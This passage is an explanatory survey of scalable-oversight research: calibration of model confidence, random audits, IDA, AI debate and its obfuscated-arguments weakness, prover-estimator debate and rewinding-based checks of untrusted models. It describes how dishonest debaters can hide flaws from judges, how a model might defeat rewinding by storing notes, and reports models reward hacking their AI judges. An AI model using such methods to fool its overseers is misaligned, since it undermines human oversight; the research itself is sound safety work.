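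In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at these predictions, except within the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), after finishing its tasks, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, but it had succeeded in 22% of them.

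In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's confidence starts to predict whether it will succeed. They had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and state their confidence after every step. Runs averaged about 14 to 32 steps, depending on the set of questions. At the end, a randomly chosen successful run had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was at most 60% halfway through and still below 70% when runs were 90% complete.

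The researchers think this is because models often change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one run, a model looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador was only 55% confident at its fourth search, which combined several clues from the question. That search led it to the right person, and its confidence then rose to 95%.

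This is a problem for predicting long deliberations, because a fallback rule has to use confidence before the slow process runs, and in this test confidence became a good guide only once the work was finished. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again. That can improve the slow process but still requires running it.

Research on whether more reasoning makes models' confidence more accurate has produced mixed results. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict how much confidence expert panels had placed in scientific statements after long deliberation. When it could write up to 384 tokens of reasoning instead of none, its overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6 to 21 percentage points.

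*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar effect. On questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned, longer reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on problems with several solutions. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as problems got harder, while models that reasoned briefly stayed confident as their results got worse.

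The type of problem probably explains some of the difference. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after solving a problem. Solving it often improved their estimates. But on logic problems, the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence and its accuracy rose from 34 to 47 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's gap was 48 points before it started solving. Both models did better on general knowledge questions.

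Longer chains of reasoning can also make a model's predictions worse when the problems are hard. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on chains of reasoning using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and the outcome. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Gemma-4-31B scored near zero on both short and long chains of easy problems. On hard problems, its score rose from about 0.04 for short chains to 0.20 for long ones. Part of this increase may come from more wrong answers, since the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

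Unfamiliar data can make fallback useless. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models on finding names, such as company names, in financial text. The table shows the results when the models answered only for the sentences where their confidence was highest.

| Test text | Sentences with an error | After keeping only the most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training text | 34.3% | Under 2% |
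| Somewhat different | 58.8% | About 15–25% |
| Very different | About 95% | No usefully large accurate group |

For similar text, the first figure in the last column comes from keeping 40% of the sentences. On very different text, the model would have to send almost everything to the slow process.

Confidence can also stop separating right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images. On clear images, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. This benefit fell to zero as the researchers added cloud or blur, and for the most overconfident models, dropping those predictions lowered accuracy. The models were confidently wrong, so their confidence could not be used to detect that the images had changed.

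*CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The first estimate should match how often the model succeeds on the question, and the second should match whether its answer is right. This training improved calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The first estimate is close to what a fallback rule needs, because it predicts before any reasoning whether the model is likely to succeed.

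Better estimates are not a guarantee. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a model that learned from one set of questions when to decline to answer, then applied the same rule to another set. According to the paper, the method gives no guaranteed limit on errors after such a change.

### Random audits

A random audit compares the predictor's answers with the results of the slow process on a random sample of questions. If the predictor's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *N* checks find no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is about 5% when *p* is 3/*N*, so an audit that finds no mistakes in *N* checks gives 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/*N*. If the audit finds one mistake, the limit rises to about 4.7/*N*.

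Each check costs a full deliberation. If that means a week of one person's work, the cost rises quickly:

| Checks without a mistake | Error rate at most | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 30 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | About 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 58 years |

Many people can do the checks at the same time, but the total work stays the same. An audit also adds little work per question if the predictor will answer millions of them.

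In IDA, comparing the distilled model's answer with the amplified answer takes only a few model calls, but it measures only the error from the latest distillation. If both answers contain the same mistake from an earlier round, they will agree and the comparison will miss it. To measure the total error, you need a correct answer from an independent source, or you have to expand the whole tree of subquestions.

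People are also inconsistent, so the audit will count many of their chance changes of mind as the predictor's mistakes. And a random audit provides little evidence about rare kinds of question, or about questions that people start asking later.

### Debate as a way to check one branch

Debate is a way to check a long argument without reading all of it. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI models defend different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them.

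Suppose one model supports its answer with an argument of 1,024 steps. A second model, the critic, selects the half to dispute, then half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, a single step remains in dispute, and the judge only has to check that one. If the critic can locate a mistake in the argument, it can narrow the dispute to the step that contains it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to some software, and the other says that a function returns the wrong value. They trace the function until they disagree only about which version of a library the software uses. A person can look this up without understanding the rest of the program.

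Beth Barnes explains in an interview with AXRP (2021) that debate and IDA both split questions into smaller ones. IDA trains a model to stand in for the whole tree of subquestions. In debate, the models criticize each other's proposals, so the judge sees only the branch on which they disagree. A system could fall back on a debate, which takes less work than a full deliberation, or use debates to audit a sample of a predictor's answers.

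### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate fails if the honest model knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that this happened easily when people debated physics problems, and in *Debate update* they call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

One of their examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factor below a certain size and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. Splitting the range further doesn't help, since almost every claim about a smaller range is true.

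Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool judges for long, because judges could learn to distrust such arguments. The physics arguments were harder to recognize. The dishonest debaters built them from claims that sounded reasonable and were about as likely to be true as false if the answer was wrong. An argument with enough of these claims usually contained a false one that supported the wrong answer, and the debaters themselves did not know which one it was.

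An honest argument can look the same, because it may also be long and depend on many steps. A critic can therefore always say that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Random checks don't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 100 of them finds it only 10% of the time.

They concluded that debate can establish only conclusions whose arguments are short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They expected many important decisions to have neither kind of argument, and thought IDA might have the same limitation. Like a long argument in a debate, an amplified answer may depend on a huge tree of subanswers, one of which is wrong.

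### Replies from 2023 to 2026

Doubly-efficient debate, a method from 2023, avoids the problem by having the models write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. An honest model can then win with a realistic amount of computation. But the models can no longer expand just the disputed part of the argument, so the method loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

The 2025 method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the branching. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The models repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question a person can answer.

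Suppose one of four claims is false but neither model knows which. The estimator can give each a 25% chance of being false. The prover can't reliably gain by disputing any of these estimates, so it can no longer win by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computation comparable to the prover's can resist wrong arguments on average.

For an honest prover to win, however, its argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have only small effects on the conclusion. The paper gives the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of the studies did, the claim still holds even if up to a sixth of all the studies are flawed. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the method rejects it. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main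 proof. The July 2026 version corrects it.

The method can also require a lot of computation, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims at each level. The exponential factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover also shrinks at every level. With the stability of the drug example and ten levels, it could be as small as one part in four million, which would be a very weak training signal.

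In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to debate's assumptions that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them tells the truth. They show how to check a single untrusted model instead, if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even when a small share of the human judgments or database lookups it uses are wrong.

Suppose that changing up to 1% of the judgments can't alter a result. A model that reports a wrong result must then have changed more than 1% of them, and 300 random checks would find at least one changed judgment about 95% of the time. The calculation is the same as for audits, but here it checks a single answer, and each check takes one small judgment instead of a whole deliberation. The method also includes a mathematical procedure for checking the work between these judgments.

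Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by saving and restoring the model's state. The checker asks a question, returns the model to its earlier state and asks another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first question. This works only if the model can't store notes elsewhere.

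In a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge, checking a result took a median of about 76 judgments, even for a computation that used 67 million. The chance of accepting a wrong result was less than one in a trillion. For so few checks to give that much certainty, the results must have been able to stay correct even if about 30% of the judgments were wrong. Few long arguments are likely to tolerate that many errors.

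No quick check can work for every computation, because if a result depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to examine all of them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that earlier methods avoided this problem by assuming either an honest opponent or a robust computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that results based on human judgment should already be robust, because people make mistakes, and that asking several people the same question can make the results more robust. But some verdicts depend on one discovery. If a single phone call reverses the fact-checker's conclusion, a random check of the week's work would probably miss that call.

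### Does debate help judges in practice?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. When only one model argued for an answer, accuracy didn't improve. Groups of people using weighted votes improved from 46% to 65%.

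Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can find a mistake in a very long argument.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing mistakes and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer debate. For problems like these, having another model look for a mistake once may therefore be a way to check a predictor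 with little compute.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate exploited weaknesses in their AI judge less than models trained in the usual way on an AI judge's ratings. The method still needs judges that are harder to exploit, and it still needs to be tested on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.
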